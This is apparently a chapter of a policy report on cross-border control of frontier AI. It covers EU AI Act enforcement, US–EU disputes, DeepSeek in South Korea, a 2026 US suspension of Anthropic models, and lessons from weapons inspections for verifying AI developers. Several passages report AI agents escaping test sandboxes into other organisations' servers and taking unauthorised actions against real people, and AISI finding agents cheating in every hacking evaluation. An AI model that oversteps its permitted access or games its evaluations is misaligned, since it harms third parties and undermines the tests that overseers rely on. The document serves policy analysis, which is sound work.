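A government can decide what a foreign developer may offer in the government's territory, even if it cannot send inspectors to the developer's offices. It doesn't need the home state's consent, and the developer can accept the government's conditions or stay out of the market. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to apply this kind of control to frontier models.

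### The reach of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024. It regulates AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or software that ranks job applicants, and separately the general-purpose models that developers build them on. Article 2 applies the Act to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers of AI systems whose output people use in the EU. An Indian consultancy using its own software to rank applicants for a German employer would have to comply even if it never sold that software in Europe.

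The Act exempts military and national security uses. It also exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, except testing "in real world conditions".

The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to do large-scale harm across the EU. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. These risks include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Most providers follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI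 Tests Regulators*, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks the four powers the Commission now has among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

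| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents about a model's training, abilities and risks | Requests to more than 30 companies in August, and later to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents |
| Evaluate | Test the model over a network, examine its source code, and appoint independent experts | None announced |
| Require measures | Make the provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None announced |
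| Fine | Take up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

Christoph puts the maximum fine for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. The European Commission calls its technical discussions with providers "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where those discussions fail. If a provider offers commitments during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can make a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk.

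In practice, these powers rely on the developer's wish to sell rather than on the home state's consent. The Commission can test an American model remotely, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. A home state could still forbid its companies to cooperate. China's Data Security Law of 2021 already bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval.

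### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives the date as 24 August; Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were Chinese.

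Responding to the break-ins by American agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that developers should "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict or even recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that Brussels had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

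Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Officially, the Commission has only requested information, and it is still assessing the replies.

A formal case would have to overcome the exemption for testing, because the agents escaped during internal tests, before the models were on the market. Bloomberg's sources think the escapes could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission might also argue that the exemption doesn't apply because an agent inside another company's servers is operating in real-world conditions. But the drafters were thinking of planned trials, not accidents, which weakens that argument. The EU's courts may have to decide, and if they side with the companies, the Commission will have no power over the activity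 that caused most of the trouble in 2026.

Staffing is another constraint. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office, which enforces these rules, had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Several advocacy groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to verify those declarations. Until the Commission tests a model itself, it relies on what the developer reports.

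The Commission has also publicly named only American companies in connection with the incidents. That is fair, since American companies reported them, but its position would be stronger if it could show that it had also questioned a Chinese developer.

### Washington's objections and threats

American officials have directed most of their complaints at other European laws, mainly the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from abusing their position. These complaints matter for AI because the Commission enforces both laws as well as the AI Act, often against the same companies.

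In December 2025 the European Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. That month the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, and Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists Mistral AI, Europe's leading model developer, among the firms named. A few weeks after the fine, the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*.

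The dispute widened in July 2026, when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and on 24 July announced an investigation into its trade practices (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). Such an investigation, under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, can end in tariffs. It may not have formally begun, since in late November a Townhall opinion column, *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging the administration to open it. In October Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, warned that European companies could face "devastating" retaliation if Brussels restricted American technology firms (Owen Evans, *US Ambassador Warns EU Of 'Devastating' Retaliation Over Tech Restrictions*, 2026).

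In September the Justice Department asked an EU court to let it support X's appeal against the fine. It accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction", although X's European headquarters are in Ireland. In Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, Regnier replies that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens. Both sides were arguing from sovereignty. By then X, which wanted to stay in Europe, had already changed the labels on its blue checkmarks and agreed to give researchers more access to its data, so its government's protest came too late to prevent those changes.

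Some European politicians have made the American suspicions easier to believe. In September Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for European affairs, called €4.6 billion from Google fines a "new revenue source" that should reduce what member states pay into the EU budget. A regulator whose fines save its member governments money will find it harder to claim that it acts only for safety, though the remark doesn't prove that the fines were unjustified.

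*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), a paper for a Washington think tank, argues that the Act's costs fall disproportionately on American companies and could weaken the United States against China. American companies probably pay most of the costs because they supply most of the models, but the same duties apply to the French company Mistral. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the United States is reaching similar protections anyway through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would show whether Washington will retaliate over AI safety, as it has threatened to do over competition and online speech.

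### South Korea and DeepSeek

Single countries can do this too. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot app became one of the most downloaded in the world. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the app was sending users' data to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and that DeepSeek had not properly explained how it handled personal information. DeepSeek admitted it had paid too little attention to Korean law. On 15 February it followed the regulator's recommendation and withdrew the app from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's stores. People who already had the app could keep using it.

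In April South Korea's regulator reported that DeepSeek had transferred data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, including the text they typed. DeepSeek changed its practices, and downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they stopped. China's foreign ministry said that Beijing had never asked companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. It had earlier complained that governments were politicising trade and technology in the name of security, but announced no retaliation against South Korea.

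DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that the company did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called this answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

South Korea succeeded partly because two American companies control how most people get apps. Regulators increasingly work through such intermediaries, which may be easier to find than the makers of the apps. An EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. That day the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

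### Whose rules a large market makes

A state that sets conditions for access to its own market avoids most of the objections to conditional sovereignty, because it protects its own people, answers to them, and does not claim that the home state has failed anyone. The rule of non-intervention does not prevent it from setting these conditions. South Korea and the EU were already doing what Michael Kratsios, speaking at the Security Council, told other governments to do.

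Ambassador Puzder put the contrary view succinctly in November, when he said that Europeans could regulate all they wanted in Europe, but they were regulating what American companies did in the United States (Infobae, *EEUU acusa a la UE de regular la actividad de empresas estadounidenses*, 2026). He was talking about rules that make large companies report on their suppliers' environmental and human rights records, but the complaint fits frontier AI at least as well. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and then sells it everywhere. European rules on how it assesses risks or guards the model therefore govern work that engineers do in San Francisco, and the result reaches American users too.

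Companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to keep a separate version for each country, so European rules spread without anyone outside Europe voting for them. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels Effect. Other governments also copy the rules into their own law. The think tank ITIF, which published Nagrath's paper, objects to this copying because it multiplies costs for American firms (ITIF 2026). This is a weak argument about legitimacy, because a parliament that copies a European law has made its own choice. The spread through companies is more troubling. Americans can at least pass laws that make developers offer them something different, whereas Kenyans mostly have to take a model that Brussels and Washington have shaped.

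The United States has itself used access to its market to influence conduct abroad. A 1989 American law banned imports of shrimp from countries whose boats did not protect sea turtles from drowning in their nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization that the United States was dictating how they fished in their own waters. In 1998 the organization's Appellate Body accepted that a state may sometimes make access to its market depend on conduct abroad, noting that the turtles migrate and also swim in American waters. But it found that the United States had applied the law unfairly, by demanding essentially the same methods as its own and by negotiating seriously with some countries but not others. The United States made the scheme more flexible, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld it. American regulators also keep out medicines from foreign factories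 that refuse to admit their inspectors.

The shrimp case concerned goods, and trade lawyers might treat an online model as a service, but the case's reasoning offers a sensible test. A condition on a foreign model is fair if it addresses a real danger to people in the regulating state, applies equally to local developers, and accepts other methods that work as well. Most of the AI Act's safety duties would pass, since a model that could help someone make a pathogen endangers people in the EU wherever its developer trained it.

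The case for enforcing copyright this way is more doubtful. The EU expects providers to respect its copyright rules even if they train their models in countries where the same copying is legal. European authors have an interest in this, but the requirement doesn't make anyone in Europe safer, and the copying may have happened entirely in the United States. Puzder's objection is most convincing here. A government that wants to keep support for its safety rules would be wise to separate them from rules like this, because combining them lets Washington attack the whole law as protectionism.

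### What conditions on sale cannot reach

Banning every OpenAI product in Australia would not have prevented the Medicare intrusion, because the agent was never on sale. A government can partly close this gap by attaching wider conditions to the products it admits. For example, Australia could let OpenAI sell ChatGPT there only if the company reports any intrusion by its models, including unreleased ones. That would give the company a reason to report, but it would have no effect on a developer that sells nothing in Australia.

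A recall also works only if somebody can take the product back. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch off access within hours. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it or pass it on, and can often remove its safeguards with a little further training. An order to withdraw such a model can stop companies in the regulator's territory from hosting or selling it, but it cannot remove copies from private computers.

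DeepSeek had published the weights of its model, so people in South Korea could still run it on their own computers after the app left the stores. This partly addressed the Korean regulator's concern, since a copy running on a computer in Seoul sends nothing to China. But a regulator who feared that the model could help terrorists would have seen the continued access as a problem. Conditions to prevent such harm are effective only if set before publication, when only the home state has direct power over the developer.

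A country's power to set conditions on market access also depends on the size of its market. Even in the EU, which has about 450 million people, many of them rich, Meta decided in 2024 not to release some of its models because it found the rules unpredictable. If Kenya demanded source code, a frontier developer could leave at little cost, and Kenyan businesses would lose tools that their competitors abroad still had. Small states can copy a larger market's conditions, which costs developers almost nothing, or set conditions jointly. The Economist suggests that a country can also gain influence by becoming a big customer, because developers would then lobby their own government against cutting it off. Few countries control something that developers need, such as the chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

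### Eighteen days in June 2026

Control through market access assumes that the developer wants to sell abroad and that its government will let it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

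The order followed a hurried 24 hours. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said the method it was shown had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. It thought applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, but it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process based on technical facts.

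The legal basis was also doubtful. The government relied on export controls, but when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. An American customer sued on 23 June. A week later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The company then began restoring access worldwide.

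The case is awkward for Kratsios, who rejected a global regulator at the UN three months after his own government had halted a deployment around the world in an evening. Nobody outside the United States had a vote or a hearing, although by Anthropic's account the release had reached hundreds of millions of people. A state may control what its companies export, and Washington never ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. But if foreigners' interests count for anything, their governments should at least have been given notice and reasons. Anthropic says that even it did not get proper reasons.

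Rasser proposes an American agency that would review frontier models under fixed legal procedures and recognise allied governments' reviews. This would give some foreign regulators a say in the decision, but only if the US government invited them.

The shutdown also gave other countries a reason to arrange substitutes. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, asked whether a country's factories would still run if America cut off access to its models and data centres. The Economist expects both the United States and China to restrict access for economic and strategic reasons, and advises other countries to build their own data centres so that they could switch to models with downloadable weights. A country that follows this advice will be safer from a sudden order from Washington, but it will depend more on models that no one, including its own regulators, can recall.

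## What the record of inspections shows

A government that controls only sales learns little about what a developer does in its data centres. Inspectors could learn more if the home state let them in. States have been turning away international inspectors for decades, usually over nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and those cases give some idea of what would happen if a state refused AI inspectors.

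### North Korea, 1993

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 it accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. The agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times, and so perhaps had much more plutonium. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that probably held waste from the separation, and testing that waste would have helped settle the question.

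In February 1993 the agency's director, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites. The agency can request one at places the state has not offered to show if it thinks the state's information is inadequate. North Korea had accepted this power in its agreement with the agency. The only earlier special inspection was in Romania in 1992, at the new government's request.

North Korea answered that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. When the agency's board insisted, North Korea gave three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no penalty, with China abstaining. The United States then opened direct talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

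Under a 1994 agreement with Washington, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The special inspection was to wait until work was well advanced on the reactors, which were never finished. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, until the deal collapsed and North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002. It tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had a clear legal right to the special inspection but never got it. The request was still worth making, because the refusal alerted other governments and led to the talks that produced the freeze.

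### Iraq, 1991 to 1998 and 2002 to 2003

Iraq had much less choice. After it lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council, acting under Chapter VII, made the ceasefire depend on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. Iraq accepted. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Their inspectors had the right to go anywhere, and Iraq would remain under sanctions until it had disarmed.

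Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors from the start. In June 1991 soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph lorries carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September Iraqi officials kept more than forty inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they would not hand back documents about nuclear weapons. The Security Council backed the inspectors, American aircraft were within range, and Iraq gave way. By 1998 UNSCOM, the UN commission in charge of the inspections, had overseen the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Iraq also admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons, after inspectors had traced tonnes of imported material for growing bacteria and a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein had defected.

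The Council was no longer united by October 1997, when France, Russia and China abstained on a resolution that threatened Iraqi officials with a travel ban. Within a week Iraq ordered the American inspectors out. Diplomats got them back in, but Iraq stopped cooperating the next year. In December 1998 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. American newspapers soon reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq, which had long called the inspectors spies, kept UN weapons inspectors out for almost four years.

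In November 2002, with American forces gathering in the region, the Council unanimously gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. The threat of force led Iraq to admit UNSCOM's successor, headed by Blix. Its inspectors worked for the UN, not for the governments that had sent them. In under four months they carried out more than 700 inspections, found no stockpiles, and made Iraq destroy about seventy missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The IAEA found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Blix asked for some months more, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. An American-led search later confirmed that there had been no stockpiles.

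### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran had also accepted nuclear inspections by treaty. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, it further agreed to delay inspectors' access to suspicious sites for no more than 24 days. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the agreement's extra rules in 2021. Meanwhile, the IAEA kept asking how uranium traces had reached sites Iran had never declared, and did not find the answers credible.

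On 12 June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left in early July. Iranian officials said the board had given Israel a pretext. Some accused the inspectors of spying, which the agency denied.

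In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume. Later that month Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, and in November Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement after the agency's board demanded a full account of its uranium. By then inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. They could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Washington and Tehran had reached a memorandum of understanding by June, but *The Peace That Was Not One*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, warned that it deferred the hardest questions.

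The bombing wrecked much of Iran's enrichment plant and caused the agency to lose track of the uranium. A government that admits inspectors shows them where its most valuable buildings are, and Iran's experience gives other governments a reason to hesitate before admitting them. The United States and China would have the same worry about their data centres, especially now that American writers have proposed sabotage to restrain rivals.

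### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members, including the United States, China and Russia. Any member may demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory, public or private, and the other member has no right to refuse. The procedure is fast:

1. The accusing state sends its evidence to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections.
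2. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an abusive request, and needs a three-quarters majority to do it. No state has a veto.
3. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival. It must normally take the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing, and let it inside, to some extent, within 108.
4. The team may spend up to 84 hours on its inspection, or longer if the inspected state agrees.

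The inspected state may protect its secrets through "managed access". It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It can also limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a breach.

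No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. After the nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, Britain accused Russia of running a secret chemical weapons programme, but it sent Moscow questions and had the OPCW test samples in Britain. An inspection that found nothing would have embarrassed Britain, and Russia, if it was guilty, might have cleared the site during the days of notice. States may also fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return.

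The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. The Senate also required a criminal search warrant if the owner of the premises does not consent. Washington would probably want the same conditions in any AI treaty, and since it treats frontier AI as a matter of national security, the president could refuse nearly every inspection.

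### The World Health Organization in Wuhan, 2021

The International Health Regulations oblige governments to report serious outbreaks and answer questions from the World Health Organization (WHO), but WHO experts can visit a country only by invitation. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. China took this as an accusation and the next month put heavy duties on Australian barley, though it denied any link. WHO members, including China, then agreed on a milder text that asked the organisation to help look for the source.

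The visit to Wuhan began in January 2021. Seventeen international experts worked with seventeen Chinese experts, and the visitors spent two of their four weeks in quarantine. They asked for the raw records of 174 early patients and received mostly summaries, according to Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team. Their joint report in March called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the same day that this possibility needed more investigation and that the team had struggled to get raw data. In July he proposed a second phase with audits of laboratories. A Chinese vice-minister of health rejected the proposal as arrogance towards science. In June 2025 the WHO's advisers were still asking for the missing data.

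China could say that it had cooperated, and the visiting experts had endorsed a conclusion they had been unable to test properly. A developer that admits evaluators but chooses what they see could benefit in the same way.

### Why some inspections worked

| Case | Had the state agreed in advance? | Did major powers back the inspectors? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | Yes, by treaty | Partly; China abstained | No special inspection, but a freeze for eight years |
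| Iraq, 1991–1998 | Only after losing a war | Yes, until about 1997 | Large-scale disarmament |
| Iraq, 2002–2003 | Under threat of invasion | Yes, until some chose war | Accurate findings, then an invasion |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | Yes, by treaty | Divided, and one of them bombed the sites | Inspectors lost track of the uranium |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspections | Yes, by treaty | Untested | No known request |
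| Wuhan, 2021 | No duty to admit anyone | China is itself a major power | A visit on China's terms |

North Korea's consent by treaty gave the IAEA the right to request access and made the country's refusal a public breach, but it did not open the sites. Inspections succeeded most in Iraq, where the major powers agreed with one another and were prepared to use force. Nobody could put that kind of pressure on the United States or China, and neither has agreed to any inspection of AI.

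Outsiders can do more about the fear of spying than about any other obstacle, and that fear has stopped agreements as well as inspections. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. According to an article in War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical calculation. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty it could accept, and visits that reassured one side gave it a chance to spy on the other. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

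Better instruments can remove one reason for governments to refuse an agreement without making them willing to accept it. In 1996 governments signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which provides for hundreds of monitoring stations and on-site inspections, but neither the United States nor China has ratified it and it is still not in force.

### What an inspector could check at an AI developer

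The evidence at a frontier developer would be mostly digital. Computing logs show how many chips ran, for how long and on which jobs. Tests on a model show some of what it can do and how it behaves. Safety records include incident reports, the results of earlier tests, and the developer's reasons for going ahead despite them. An inspector could also look at how the company isolates the machines on which it tests its agents, since several developers failed at this in 2026.

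#### Counting chips and computing time

Verification research has concentrated on computing power, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that are hard to hide. About 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how the checks could work between hostile governments. Inspectors would first visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They could start this now if the home state let them in.

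The harder part is finding out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest accounting for computing time much as an audit accounts for money. A data centre with 10,000 chips, for example, can supply 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. The operator keeps a register of every job, and the inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs to confirm that the entries are true. If the verified jobs account for 7 million chip-hours, the other 200,000 are too few for a training run that needs several million. The inspectors don't need to know the purpose of every job, as long as too little time is left over for a forbidden one.

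Inspectors could also limit the equipment. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. If each group of, say, 128 chips had fast internal connections and a slow one to the outside, the data centre could still serve customers but could not combine its groups efficiently to train a large model. Inspectors could check this by examining the cables, without seeing the code.

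#### Testing a model without seeing it

A state that wants to test a foreign model may not want to reveal its questions, particularly if they concern weapons, and the developer will not hand over its weights. Some recent chips partly solve this problem with a feature called confidential computing. Both sides agree on a program and inspect it. The program then runs the secret tests on the secret model inside a sealed part of the chip, and each side sees only the score. The inspectors also need proof that the model they tested is the one the developer uses, which they could get by comparing digital fingerprints of the two.

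The UN board warns that this protection would probably not withstand every attack by a well-resourced state. It suggests that rival governments might build and guard a neutral data centre together. Experts consulted on more elaborate chip-based checks gave estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Scher and Thiergart think that most of the methods they examined need years of development, but that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. This makes the home state's consent more important, because the methods that are ready are also the most intrusive.

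An article in War on the Rocks argues that a series of simple confirmations from inspections, combined with data on electricity use and hiring, could show a rival how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. AI makes such inferences easier, and a rival could store the records and analyse them later with better AI. The article therefore recommends that the inspected party be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept, not just receive a promise that they will ignore what they should not have seen.

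#### What nobody can check

Even the company that built a model cannot establish some important facts about it. Researchers cannot yet read a model's inner workings reliably enough to prove what it will do in a new situation. Tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous but not that it is unable to. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found that agents show greater abilities when given more computing power. It also found agents cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability (AISI's research blog, July 2026). A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak, the test was short or the model behaved oddly.

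Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. As training methods improve, a developer can train a more capable model without exceeding the limit. Scher and Thiergart add that a state could split a forbidden run among many sites, so inspectors might have to watch data centres with only about 5,000 chips. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can inspect every computer that holds a copy.

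Staff can fill some of these gaps. In interviews or as protected whistleblowers, they can reveal what a company knew and chose to ignore, which chips cannot record. In Iraq, a defector helped expose facts that the government had hidden for four years.

The most useful check for an affected state may also be one of the least intrusive. Australia mainly needs to know whether OpenAI's test machines can still reach other people's computers, and an expert could find that out without learning how OpenAI trains its models. The record of what one agent did in one portal would also reveal little of commercial value. Australia does not need an inspection system like those in arms-control treaties to get this information.

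### When the developer agrees and its government does not

In the weapons cases, governments were hiding programmes they ran themselves. AI developers are mostly private companies, and several have welcomed foreign testers while their government objected. Britain's AISI, founded in 2023, has tested unreleased models from the leading laboratories under voluntary agreements. In November and December 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

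This arrangement gave AISI access but no authority. On 16 June 2026, four days after the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before their launch and that Anthropic had released them anyway. In the reply recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister did not dispute this. She said that AISI had tested both models and that the government had advised British companies on protecting themselves, but she did not take up the suggestion that AISI should have power to delay a launch. The US officials who forced the withdrawal had acted after a tip from an American company.

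#### The American request

AISI's access then became uncertain. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time the institute had missed one of the company's pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A week earlier, OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when it was released (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

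On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports an American official's explanation that the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added, "Because they're American companies". The security reason is reasonable, since a model that finds security flaws could expose American systems if it leaked. But it supports a short delay, and no one announced a time limit.

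About two weeks later the administration changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that companies could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change the next day. Asked how long it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Britain regained its access by lobbying as a close ally, and Kenya could hardly count on the same treatment.

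#### Whether a home state could forbid it

International law would not prevent a home state from banning foreign tests of its companies' models. A state may regulate the companies on its territory, and a foreign institute has no right to test a model merely because its maker is willing. It is less clear whether American law already allows such a ban. The order of June 2026 relied on export controls, and lawyers at Mayer Brown call the order's legal reasoning novel in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised companies that letting someone use software remotely, without transferring the technology or source code, was not an export. A bill to extend the controls to remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

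A ban on remote testing would be open to challenge until Congress acted, while a ban on sending model weights to London would be easier to defend. In September, the White House made a request instead of imposing a ban. Anthropic appears to have complied, and it had good reason to, because two of its products had recently been shut down overnight.

Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators desks, access badges and the right to publish their main findings without the company's approval, and Altman and Elon Musk supported the plan (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). The company's invitation would normally be enough under international law for foreign evaluators to work in an American office, because guests who cannot compel anyone to answer are not exercising a foreign government's authority. The United States could still refuse them visas. A company's promise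 may not last either. Ough recalls that OpenAI dissolved a safety unit within a year of announcing it in 2023.

A home state that stops willing companies from accepting inspections has a weaker moral position than one that protects companies from unwanted inspectors, because it cannot claim to be defending their privacy or property. It can still argue that unreleased models are a matter of national security, but it then takes on more responsibility for what they do. Under the *Corfu Channel* judgment, a state's duty to warn others depends largely on what it knows. A government that insists on testing every model first will know more about the dangers than anyone else, so it could not plead ignorance if it found a threat to British hospitals and kept quiet.

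Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor its government can prevent testing. AISI has tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and estimated that they matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But these tests come after publication and show nothing about the developer's training or internal safety records.

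### The British test that went wrong

Testers can cause the kind of harm they are looking for. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

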